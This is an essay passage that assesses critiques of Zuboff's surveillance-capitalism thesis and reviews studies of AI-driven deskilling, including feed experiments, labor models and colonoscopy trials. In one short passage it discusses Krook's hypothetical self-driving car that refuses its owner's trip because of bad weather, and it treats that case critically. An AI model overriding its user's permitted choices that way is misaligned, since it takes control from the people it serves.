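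Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 active American users to either the ranked feed or one showing the newest posts first for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump, but did not change their party allegiance. Those who switched away from it showed no comparable change. The ranking led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, which the researchers think explains the difference. This could also explain why turning off the ranking on Meta's platforms had so little effect, since users there had already had a ranked feed for years.

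Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that reorders X feeds without needing the platform's permission. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, it showed 1,256 volunteers more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The volunteers' feelings toward the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

A two-point shift falls short of mind control, and nobody knows how long it lasted. But both studies are evidence that feeds have some political influence, and neither effect depended on the personality profiles that drew so much attention after 2016. The owner of a feed chooses what millions of people see first. Doctorow's point about a dominant search engine also applies to feeds. A company with few rivals can influence people through what it shows them, even if it understands them poorly.

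### Labor, the state and law

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, objects less to Zuboff's claims about steering than to her claim that steering now drives capitalism. In his long review, which cristobalrn (2021) summarizes in Spanish in *Capitalism's new clothes*, he traces her method to Alfred Chandler, a business historian and her colleague at Harvard. Chandler explained economic change by how successful firms adapted to new conditions. Morozov thinks Zuboff does the same and ends up arguing in a circle that companies practice surveillance capitalism because surveillance capitalism requires it.

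Morozov's simpler theory is that technology companies want long-term profits, and that they collect data and influence behavior where that helps. Uber, for example, didn't depend on advertising and lost billions of dollars a year, but investors kept funding it because they hoped it would outlast its competitors. Amazon used data from its Kindle reading device both to recommend books and to sell ads, so it fits both the good and the bad kinds of capitalism in Zuboff's scheme. Morozov's theory would also still apply if the industry moved from targeted ads to cloud computing or artificial intelligence.

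Because the theory fits nearly every company, it is hard to dispute, but it also cannot explain why some companies watch their customers and others do not. Zuboff's account of Google after 2001 explains how one company came to depend on watching people, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the rest of the economy must follow.

Morozov's complaint about labor is harder to answer. Zuboff treats users' behavior as the source of Google's wealth, but the company also depends on its engineers and on the people who write the pages it indexes. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, Morozov says she never explains how the digital economy as a whole produces value, which makes it difficult to judge her claim that surveillance capitalism is its worst form. He asks why anyone should worry more about Alexa listening to customers than about how Amazon manages its warehouse workers. The question is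 awkward for Zuboff because she began her career studying who controlled the work in a pulp mill.

Rob Lucas doubts that the drive for perfect prediction makes economic sense. Advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it, so their profits limit how much Google and Facebook can earn from it. Customers' money is limited too, so two shoe companies cannot both buy a guarantee that a runner will spend her last hundred dollars with them. An advertising company therefore does best with predictions just good enough to keep several shoe companies bidding for her attention, and spending more to make them perfect would be "throwing money in a hole". In an article on collective action, Zuboff (2019) maintains that Google's success is "only incidentally related to advertising" and comes from its ability to predict. But Lucas's argument depends only on where the companies' revenue comes from, and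 he notes that almost all of Google's and Facebook's came from ads.

Lucas is more worried about the state. Zuboff describes governments that failed to restrain companies or ignored what they did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lucas replies that the American state had led the development of computing and had long gathered information for its own purposes. In the 1970s TRW, a company with close ties to the CIA, already held records on tens of millions of consumers and sold them to lenders. A person can ignore a creepy ad for shoes more easily than a police force that uses the same records to find protesters before they can organize.

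Kapczynski makes a similar argument about law. Zuboff says that surveillance capitalism thrives on lawlessness, and Kapczynski answers that its companies could hardly operate without law. Trade secrecy lets them keep data and algorithms to themselves. Contract law makes their terms of service binding, and American law protects them from most liability for what their users post. Companies have also argued that the Constitution protects selling data as a form of speech. Kapczynski does not deny that Zuboff mentions some of these rules, but thinks she gives readers little help deciding which to change. This criticism strengthens Zuboff's view that nothing about the technology is inevitable, because legislators and judges can rewrite the rules they made.

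Kapczynski also objects to Zuboff's use of "we". A teenager who spends too long on Instagram and a disabled person who loses benefits because of a computer program are both subject to digital power, but they do not suffer equally. The disabled person is also harmed without being steered. Similarly, a defendant kept in jail before trial because of a faulty algorithm loses nearly every choice he had, even though no one tried to predict what he would buy. On the relational account of autonomy, such cases are more serious than most cases in Zuboff's 2019 book.

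Kapczynski finds the same blind spot in a story Zuboff tells to show what machines have removed from debt collection. Jim Ford, sent to repossess an elderly couple's car, learned that they had to choose between medicine and car payments, and paid the debt himself. Zuboff admires the human judgment that a remote lock would have eliminated. Kapczynski wonders why anyone would be comfortable with an economy in which the couple's medicine depended on who came for the car.

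### Prediction, influence and manipulation

Even if companies could steer people well, Zuboff would need some way of saying which influences threaten autonomy, since nobody grows up without influence.

In two 2019 articles, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. People being persuaded can consider the reasons or incentives they are given, and people being coerced know that they have no acceptable alternative left. People being manipulated don't know that someone is influencing their decision, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Digital platforms make manipulation easier because they can learn each person's weaknesses and adjust what that person sees while seeming to be a neutral background.

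One of their examples is an internal Facebook document that the newspaper *The Australian* described in 2017. In it, the company told an advertiser that it could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. If an advertiser did use such information to sell a girl a diet product when she felt worthless, she might see the ad without knowing why it appeared then.

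By this definition, the BUY button timed to a runner's elation is manipulative if she does not realize why it appeared then, while the remote lock on a car is closer to coercion.

Some philosophers, including Michael Klenk (2021), argue that manipulation is often hidden but need not be. Klenk argues that manipulators are people who do not care whether their influence helps others see good reasons for what they do. A mother who makes her son feel guilty about moving abroad may be manipulating him even though he knows exactly what she is doing. On Klenk's view, Zuboff's complaint about the companies' indifference matters more than her complaint about their secrecy. But the definition given by Susser and his colleagues is the one that fits autonomy understood as freedom from covert steering.

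In the beauty retailer's campaign, perhaps 80 women bought something because the ad matched their personality. If the matching secretly exploited their weaknesses, it wronged them. The researchers also tried it on everyone else, and trying to manipulate people may be wrong even when it fails. But a failed attempt doesn't change the person's decision. So the small effects measured in these experiments do not excuse companies that manipulate people, but they do rule out the claim that targeted ads have robbed most people of their self-direction.

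### Power without checks

The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with him. He considers a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still not free, because he lives as he wishes only with the master's permission and has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this *domination*. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, without being forced to take account of the other's interests.

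Applied to platforms, this means Zuboff would only need to show that a company can interfere in choices that matter to people, and that they have no effective way to check it. That is much easier than showing that Facebook changed anyone's vote. A platform can close an account or move a business far down its search results, often without giving a reason. Amazon can watch what outside sellers do on its site and then compete with them, one of the powers that Kapczynski says Zuboff neglects. A seller who depends on Amazon for most of her income has to avoid displeasing it, even if it never treats her badly.

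Zuboff herself complains, in an interview with Perrigo (2021), *Shoshana Zuboff on Building an Internet That Lets Democracy Flourish*, that a handful of people rule public discussion for profit, and that "We never voted for them and cannot influence them." In *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense*, a sympathetic review, the legal scholar Scott Skinner-Thompson reads the 2019 book as a warning about the public's power to govern itself as well as about individuals. Both concerns stand despite the finding that most ads have very little effect.

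But if a company can shift votes by only a fraction of a percentage point, its power to dominate people *by steering them* is also small, whether or not it uses that power. The argument that companies dominate people therefore has to rest mostly on what they can plainly do, such as exclude people, rank them, set terms they cannot refuse and hand over their records. Anyone who makes this argument must give up the claims that companies have already automated human behavior or that people no longer know what they want. Domination concerns a person's standing in relation to others, so it fits the relational account of autonomy. A dominated person may still form her own purposes, free of covert influence.

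Surveillance capitalism is also less distinctive if the problem with it is domination. Apple's power over its app store is domination if nobody can check it, however well the company protects its customers' data. So is the power of a landlord or a boss whom people cannot afford to leave. Doctorow's remedy also becomes more attractive, because a person who can easily move her contacts and photographs to a rival service depends less on the first one. Zuboff is right that breaking up a company would not stop data collection, but a breakup could reduce this dependence.

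Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival view of freedom, object that being under someone's power does not by itself make people less free. In their view, people lose freedom according to how likely others are to interfere with them. By that standard, a platform's power to close accounts hardly reduces its users' freedom if it almost never closes them unfairly. Pettit would say that these users still have a master and are only lucky that it treats them well. People who rely on one company for their income or friendships may find his answer more convincing than people who only use it to look up train times.

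### Epistemic inequality and the 2022 article

Zuboff moved toward an argument about power in a 2020 chapter called "Caveat Usor", or "let the user beware". The chapter centers on *epistemic inequality*, or unequal access to learning, and says companies create this inequality by capturing, analyzing and selling information. Zuboff says the gap is growing between what people can know and what others can know about them. She is restating her earlier idea of the division of learning as an injustice like unequal wealth.

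Shifting the argument to unequal knowledge helps Zuboff answer Doctorow, because Google knows far more about its users than they know about Google, even if every ad it sells is a waste of money. It also helps her answer Lucas, who objects that nobody can steal data because people who are spied on still have their behavior afterward. Zuboff can accept that and still object to who learns from the data.

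The 2020 election studies are themselves an example of such inequality. The academics could test the effects of Facebook's feed only because Meta let them. Michael Wagner, whom the project invited as an independent observer, concluded that the researchers had "independence by permission". Meta can refuse next time, so the public depends on its cooperation even to find out whether the company is influencing people.

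Yet knowing more than someone else does not by itself take away that person's autonomy. A doctor knows things about a patient's body that the patient will never understand, and the patient is usually better off for it. The doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, and a court or a medical board can enforce it. The companies' knowledge is troubling because they have no comparable duty, so Zuboff needs something like Pettit's argument to connect epistemic inequality with freedom. The concept also does little to address Kapczynski's point about unequal harm, because Zuboff divides the world mainly into companies and everyone else, which again puts the teenager on Instagram and the defendant awaiting trial in the same group.

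Zuboff says more about the state in her 2021 essay *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*. She argues that American intelligence agencies wanted data that the Constitution made it hard for them to collect, which gave them a reason to leave the internet companies alone. She quotes the CIA's chief technology officer, who said in 2013 that the agency aimed "to collect everything and hang on to it forever" and credited companies such as Google and Facebook with making this possible. This answers part of Lucas's criticism by giving the state a motive, but Zuboff still treats the state mainly as a customer that chose not to intervene, whereas Lucas describes it as helping to build the system.

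Zuboff addresses politics most fully in her 2022 article, where she writes that surveillance capitalism "is what happened when US democracy stood down". She describes the companies as an institutional order, a lasting system of power with its own rules, that competes with democracy for control over information. In her account, the companies first turned human behavior into something they could sell, then gathered the knowledge this produced, and later used both to influence behavior and take over work that belongs to governments. She concludes that regulating the later harms, such as disinformation, will fail unless democracies abolish the data collection that leads to them.

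Law is now central to Zuboff's account, which largely answers Kapczynski's complaint that she could not explain what sustains private power. But the phrase "stood down" still suggests that law was absent, whereas Kapczynski would say it was helping the companies. Zuboff still says little about workers, so Morozov's objection about labor stands.

In 2019 Zuboff still thought that Apple might have led the way to a better capitalism, a hope that both Morozov and Kapczynski found strange. In 2022 she listed it among the surveillance capitalist giants. One of her main examples is the software that Apple and Google built during the Covid-19 pandemic to warn people who had been near an infected person. Some governments, including France's, wanted an app that would send the data to a central system. Such an app could not work properly on the companies' phones, and the companies refused to change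 them.

Many privacy researchers preferred the companies' design, which kept the data on people's phones. But the two companies had chosen it over what an elected government had asked for, and no voter could remove them. Zuboff is right that this is a remarkable power, but it comes from the control over devices that Doctorow had been writing about, not from predicting or shaping behavior.

Zuboff still claims that platforms can steer people. The article also presents Trump's 2016 campaign as an achievement in influencing behavior from a distance. Journalists at Britain's Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that the campaign had sorted millions of Black voters into a category labeled "Deterrence", for people it hoped would stay at home. The label is good evidence of what the campaign wanted. Black turnout did fall in 2016, but it had been unusually high when Barack Obama was on the ballot. Nobody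 withheld the ads from a random group of voters to measure how much of the fall the ads caused.

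## How Zuboff's ideas have been applied to AI at work

Zuboff's 1988 theory dealt with computers that ran machinery and processed forms. *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence*, an article Jarrahi wrote before ChatGPT appeared, is the most direct attempt to extend the theory to artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that AI can both automate and informate work, as earlier computers could, but to a greater extent.

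AI can automate work that earlier computers could not. The designers of the discount chain's collection system could build in only the parts of Bill Smith's expertise that somebody could state as rules. A machine-learning system learns from examples, so it can acquire some of the know-how that skilled people cannot put into words. Jarrahi fears that this will lead to "cognitive complacency", in which employees follow a system's directions without learning anything about the work.

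AI can also informate by finding patterns in an organization's data that nobody had noticed. One of Jarrahi's examples is the "corporate knowledge graph", an idea from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. It would map who communicates with whom and who knows what, which would help a new employee find the right colleague to ask but also let managers see who had been talking to whom. Jarrahi calls this kind of shared view an "information panopticon". The name is odd because the prisoners in Bentham's panopticon could not watch their guards, while Jarrahi's idea is closer to Zuboff's demand that workers and managers see the same data.

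Jarrahi's article has dated in one respect. Jarrahi expected AI to supply predictions and people to supply judgment, so a program might find legal precedents but could not plan how to win a case. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI was writing about three-quarters of the new code at Google and engineers were approving it. Much of such an engineer's job is deciding whether to accept what the AI has produced.

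### Prompting, checking and editing

Crowston and Bolici (2025) model work with an AI system in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*. A person assesses a task, gives the system an input, evaluates the output, accepts it, edits it or asks again, and completes the task. Expertise can make a difference in the prompting, evaluating and editing. Where it makes little difference to any of these, a novice with the system can do about as well as an expert. Crowston and Bolici call this levelling, and count it as deskilling because the job no longer needs an expert.

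Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied AI assistance among 5,179 customer support agents. If a customer writes that she has been unable to log in since changing her phone, an agent without AI has to work out the likely cause, find the right instructions and explain them. With AI, the system reads the chat and suggests a document, so the agent has no prompt to write and nothing to edit. The agent still has to judge whether the document fits, but that is fairly easy, and the customer can judge too. Expertise adds little at any point, so the model predicts that the gap between less skilled and more skilled agents will narrow. With AI, agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most skilled gained very little.

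The prediction changes if the system often makes suggestions that look right but are wrong, because experienced people will reject them faster. This happens in medical coding, where a system reads patients' records and proposes billing codes. In a study by Wang and colleagues, 80 coders used such a system and 468 did not. All those who used it became more productive, but the experienced ones gained most because evaluating the suggestions still required expertise.

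In a study of credit card sales, an AI system made the first telephone call to find out who was interested, and human agents talked only to the promising customers. Crowston and Bolici count this as upskilling. The AI had taken over the routine part of the job. The best agents did far better than the worst at the remaining work because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions they hadn't been trained for.

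These labels describe what a job demands, not what a person can do without the system. Crowston and Bolici leave open whether a support agent who solves more problems with AI is learning from its suggestions or merely passing them on. In the sales case, if beginners used to learn how to talk to customers by making the easy first calls, the job now demands more skill but gives them less chance to learn it.

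The evidence for the model's three parts is also uneven. Evaluation mattered in several studies, but Crowston and Bolici found none in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage. In about half of their cases, the system took its input directly from the task, so no one needed to write a prompt.

The model implies that a system with more faults may preserve more skill. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, expert recruiters with a less accurate AI read job applications more carefully and judged them better than those who simply followed a more accurate one. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which employers would sometimes choose a worse system on purpose, because paying people to stay alert becomes too expensive when the AI hardly ever makes a mistake.

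Sometimes the system gives the orders, which leaves the worker nothing to prompt, evaluate or edit. Crowston and Bolici report that Holm and Lorenz (2022) found faster work, tighter constraints and less autonomy where computers gave orders, especially in medium-skilled jobs. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, summarize the same study as finding that this use of AI reduces autonomy at all skill levels. The same software could give either advice or orders, so this result supports Zuboff's view that much depends on how an organization uses a machine.

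### A screen that gives the answer

An operator in one of Zuboff's mills who saw that the pulp was too thick had to work out why, which took the intellective skill that Zuboff hoped computers would call for. A language model in the same control room could report that the water supply had probably failed and recommend a remedy. In 1988, people whose physical work had been automated could, at least in principle, move up to reasoning about the data. It is much less clear what they should move up to when that reasoning is automated too.

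Other parts of the comparison hold. People who work with AI still need an independent way to check what the screen shows them, and the system can still record what they do. Managers still decide whether to train them and whether to let them act on what they learn.

AI is also harder to interpret than a mill's instruments. An engineer can explain how a sensor measures pulp, and a programmer could have read the rules in the collection system. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, stores what it has learned as a huge number of numerical weights. Jarrahi quotes researchers who say that even with a complete description of these weights, it is hard to tell what patterns a network is using or where it might go wrong. Linda Winthrop knew her bank's calculations, so she could catch its errors by reworking the figures. Repeating a neural network's calculations would only give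 her the same answer, so she would have to check it another way.

To informate such work, an organization would have to give people information about how the AI reached its answer as well as about the work itself. Jarrahi suggests an "intelligent interface layer" between the employee and the AI. It might use LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of the input most influenced a particular result. A loan officer might learn that a refusal rested mainly on one missed payment. This explanation is useful, but it is approximate and does not show whether a missed payment should count so heavily.

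People can also fail to learn from explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites evidence that people often follow wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation, and that such explanations do not seem to make them better at deciding. The paper instead proposes explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make. In the mill, if an operator suspected a faulty thickness sensor, the system might point out that the water-flow reading had also dropped, which a fault in that sensor would not cause. The operator could then use the same reasoning without help next time.

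In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan want developers to build systems that work in readable steps from the start. These "white box agents" would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people could step in along the way. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI produced finished programs as machine code that people could not read. They think programmers would have found this dystopian, and that lawyers and doctors are now in roughly that position.

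One obstacle is a shortage of data. Software developers have left public records of every revision they made, but few such records exist of how a lawyer gets from a first draft to a final one. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are now rushing to collect them, and that Meta is recording its own employees' work. Most of this effort is aimed at automation, though the same records could help build white box agents. Zuboff similarly argued that one computer system could be put to two uses, though now the machine learns from information that employees supply.

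Readable steps would help only people with the time and authority to use them. The stock-transfer clerks in Zuboff's 1988 book could do nothing with the information on their screens. An engineer who can see every line of AI-written code is not much better off if they have to approve it faster than anyone could read it.

### A claim credited to the wrong book

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. They write that their results exemplify what Zuboff's 2019 book identifies as the "cognitive dimension" of surveillance capitalism, in which automated decision-making undermines people's ability to analyze things for themselves. The citation is doubtful and gives no page number. They may have made it because, since 2019, Zuboff has been better known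 for her work on surveillance than for her work on skill.

Zuboff's claim that people stop understanding their work when a system takes over their decisions comes from her 1981 paper and her 1988 book. Her 2019 book is mainly about the steering of behavior, and when she linked autonomy to critical thinking in her Harvard Gazette interview, she blamed lost self-direction, not reliance on a tool. The 1988 book would have been the better citation, because a reader sent to the 2019 book might look for covert steering in a study that contains no evidence of it.

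The study is also weak evidence of deskilling. Its three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people joined or dropped out between rounds. The share who thought they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90 percent (18 of 20) in the first round to 73 percent (16 of 22) in the third. Hümmer and colleagues describe this as skill erosion, but they had asked about confidence. Using AI may have made people more modest, or the newcomers may have been less sure of themselves, since the proportion of students rose from 43 to 61 percent.

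Participants also worked on four math problems, ranging from finding 20 percent of 150 to maximizing a profit under several constraints. They got 75.0 percent of the answers right in the first round, 76.1 percent in the second and 72.3 percent in the third. They could use ChatGPT and were never tested without it, so these figures measure how well they did with its help.

One result bears on Zuboff's worry about people who cannot challenge a machine. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their solution was correct rose from 64 to 94 percent, while only about half of the answers were right in either round. But the question about belief was meant for people who had used ChatGPT, whereas the accuracy figure covers everyone who answered. The accuracy figures for the last round also conflict. A summary table gives 13 percent correct, but the detailed count gives 11 out of 23, or 48 percent.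 Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot and warn that it cannot show what caused the changes.

### From lost skill to lost autonomy

Zuboff never fully worked out how losing skill might lead to losing autonomy. Krook (2025) argues for a connection in *When Autonomy Breaks*. His definition of autonomy rules out all external control, not just covert steering.

1. AI becomes better than people at more and more decisions.
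2. People hand these decisions over, because deciding for themselves gives worse results.
3. Institutions come to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones.
4. People who no longer decide things lose skills such as critical thinking.
5. They end up living under the control of a machine, with no way back.

Unusually, Krook assumes the AI acts in people's best interests. He thinks people would still be badly off, because no reward can make up for lost autonomy.

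The first step needs little defense because AI can already do so much. The second is convincing only where people agree on what counts as a better result. Insurance claims can show whether a machine drives more safely than a person, but nothing comparable shows whom someone should marry or what work is worth doing. An adviser may know far more about how to reach a goal and still be no better able to choose it. Krook points to dating apps whose users are tired of looking through profiles, and to a company considering chatbots that would date each other on users' behalf. But people who are tired of searching have not given up choosing a partner. He also cites a survey in which people were willing to use AI for legal advice about tax, tenancy and traffic, but not about divorce.

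For the third step, Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the weather is bad. Somebody would have to give the car that power, and a legislature could require an override, as it could for a program that turns down loans. Zuboff would recognize this as inevitabilism, since Krook treats a decision about who is in charge as a consequence of the machine's intelligence.

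The evidence for the fourth step is still limited. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that heavier AI users tend to score worse on critical thinking, but that this does not show that anyone's skill declined. People who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. Experiments that remove access to AI are more informative, but they test particular tasks, not the ability to run one's own life.

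Whether the fifth step follows depends on which skill people lose. People who forget how to drive can still decide where to go, but losing the ability to compare options or recognize a bad argument takes away part of what they need to form purposes. Losing the skill of checking a system falls between these cases, because it doesn't itself steer people but removes a defense against being steered. In Krook's scenario the AI is benevolent and nobody tries to steer people, so they are more like the slave of Pettit's kindly master, who is left alone but remains in the master's power.

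Krook compares their situation to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult it considers unable to manage, as happened to the singer Britney Spears from 2008 to 2021. The comparison is inexact, because a court steps in when it thinks someone is already incapable, whereas the people Krook describes become incapable after handing over their decisions. But it suggests why the loss of skill matters. Spears's conservatorship could end because people outside it could judge that it should. If everyone had lost that ability, nobody could tell whether the arrangement still served them, and a decision they could once have reversed would have become permanent.

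### Whether firms choose the loss

At work, the employer often decides how much people rely on AI. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which incentives push employees to use AI as much as possible, whether or not it improves their work. It warns that forced use gradually makes people less able to do their jobs without AI. *Brainrot* (2026) cites Ferdman's similar argument that deskilling by AI is a structural problem. If so, telling individual employees to think harder will not help much.

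Qin and Cheon trace labor process theory, the tradition of Braverman and his successors, from Marx to the present. The theory starts from the idea that an employer buys a person's capacity to work for a certain time and then has to turn it into actual work. On this view, managers need control to make a profit even if they feel secure in their authority, whereas Zuboff gave more weight to their insecurity.

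Later theorists allowed for more ways of managing workers than Braverman had. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, close supervision with little discretion, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom and expect them to use it for the firm's benefit. Michael Burawoy found machinists who had turned meeting their quotas into a game and enjoyed it. Employees who compete to use the most AI may be playing a similar game, which would help explain why they don't object to something that could make them lose their skills. These additions make the theory more realistic but less useful for predicting what a given firm will do, since it can explain both tight control and generous freedom as ways of making a profit.

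Singh and colleagues make more specific predictions with a two-period mathematical model. In the model, an AI outperforms the employee when it works, but it sometimes fails and the employee has to take over. The firm chooses how much to involve the employee while the AI is working. More involvement lowers output now, because the AI would have done better, but it preserves or builds the employee's skill for later.

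A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the AI gets 90 percent of tasks right when it is available, an employee alone gets 60 percent right, and the AI is unavailable for 10 tasks in every 100. The firm gives the employee 18 of the other 90 tasks for practice. The employee gets about 11 of these right, while the AI would have gotten about 16, so the firm loses about 5 correct tasks. Suppose also that practice raises the employee's success rate to 80 percent by the next period, while an employee without practice slips to 40 percent. On the 10 tasks for which the AI is unavailable, the practiced employee gets 8 right and the other gets 4. The firm has given up 5 correct tasks to gain 4, so it would do better to let the skill decline. If the AI were unavailable for 20 tasks in 100, giving the employee the same share of the remaining tasks would again lose about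 5 correct tasks but would gain 8.

A more reliable AI can therefore weaken a firm's reason to keep people skilled. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of this problem as one of the "ironies of automation". The more reliable a system is, the less able its operators are to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and adds that some users may never develop the skills they would need to take over. If firms respond as the model predicts, they will make the problem worse by cutting back on practice when operators are already getting less of it.

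The results change when employees can leave. Singh and colleagues assume that competing firms pay about the same, so a firm can attract people by offering work that builds their skills. A firm whose employees cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If employees can leave, the firm may favor the more skilled, for whom extra skill is worth more on the labor market. If employees care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less in their skills than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit.

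This supports Zuboff's claim that the loss of skill is partly an organizational choice, and firms have practical ways to avoid it. Singh and colleagues report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it. But in the model, a firm may let skill decline because it has weighed the costs correctly, not because its managers are shortsighted or insecure, as in Zuboff's explanation. Competition for employees helps only if they can tell which jobs will teach them something. The young consultants in Orlikowski's study liked the software that had reduced the skill in their jobs, so they would have had no reason to leave.

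### When automation is worth the lost skill

Some people argue that losing a skill to automation is often nothing to regret. Krook cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars led to 88 percent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and 92 percent fewer for injuries. If everyone switched to such cars, most people would eventually forget how to drive, but far fewer would get hurt. They could still go where they liked, as long as the car's system allowed the trip.

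Keeping people involved can also make the work worse. Singh and colleagues cite a review of experiments which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. If a hospital kept its doctors in practice by having them read scans without a more accurate AI, it would expose current patients to more risk for the benefit of future ones. Unger and Narayanan, who want less automation than the industry does, accept that automation is sometimes good and that people sometimes oppose it out of narrow self-interest.

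The case is strongest for skills that people need only for the task itself, and for machines that fail rarely or harmlessly. It is weaker where the same skill lets people check the machine or learn something harder. An organization may also struggle to predict which skills it will need again. Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accountants relied on highly automated software. The company had no reason to miss the skills they had forgotten until it switched to a less automated package and found that they could no longer carry out one of its accounting processes, which disrupted the business.

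Even when automation is worth the lost skill to a firm, it may not be worth it to the employees. The firm keeps the extra output, but employees who change jobs take with them only the skills they still have. In the 100-task example, letting the skill decline put the firm one task ahead, but it left the employee with a 40 percent success rate without the AI, when it could have been 80 percent.

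## What studies find about skill after working with AI

Singh and colleagues assume in their model that people lose skill when a machine does their work and keep or build it when they practice. Zuboff assumed much the same in 1988, and researchers can now test her account on AI. If she was right, experienced people should get worse at whatever they stop doing themselves, beginners should fail to learn what the AI does for them, and both should become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

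To test any of this, a researcher has to test people without the AI after they have worked with it, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Most research on earlier computers did neither, because it measured the skills jobs required rather than the skills people had.

### Do experienced doctors get worse?

The best evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, which has a standard measure of skill. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems analyze the video live and mark anything that looks like a growth.

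*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at these centers switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

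But other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The later patients also differed somewhat in age and sex, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

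With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, higher than the 22.4 percent without AI in the same months but no higher than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already become less careful through using it. But the figures would look much the same if haste or a different mix of patients had lowered detection in all examinations, with and without AI.

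The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest. Doctors who have an unusually good three months tend to do worse in the next three anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the steepest falls.

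Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers think that people who get used to such a system become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them. A less attentive doctor may still know how to search, and three months is a short time to forget a skill practiced for decades. Patients would be worse off either way, but a hospital might restore doctors' attention much faster than it could retrain them.

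*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other groups looked for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimeters, a less well-tested measure than the adenoma detection rate.

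The six experienced doctors found such growths in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI. Their rate without it afterward was 36.3 percent, which did not differ significantly from their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

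The Norwegian results contradict the Polish ones less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, the experienced doctors' rate could still have fallen by about five points. These doctors also got no benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors were no better in the last phase than in the first, about seventeen months earlier. They might have learned less than they should have in that time, although another study found that trainees' detection levels off after about 300 examinations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

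Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, spent three years studying a Japanese center that had put AI in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matched for similar patients. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better even in the rooms without it. The others neither improved nor declined there.

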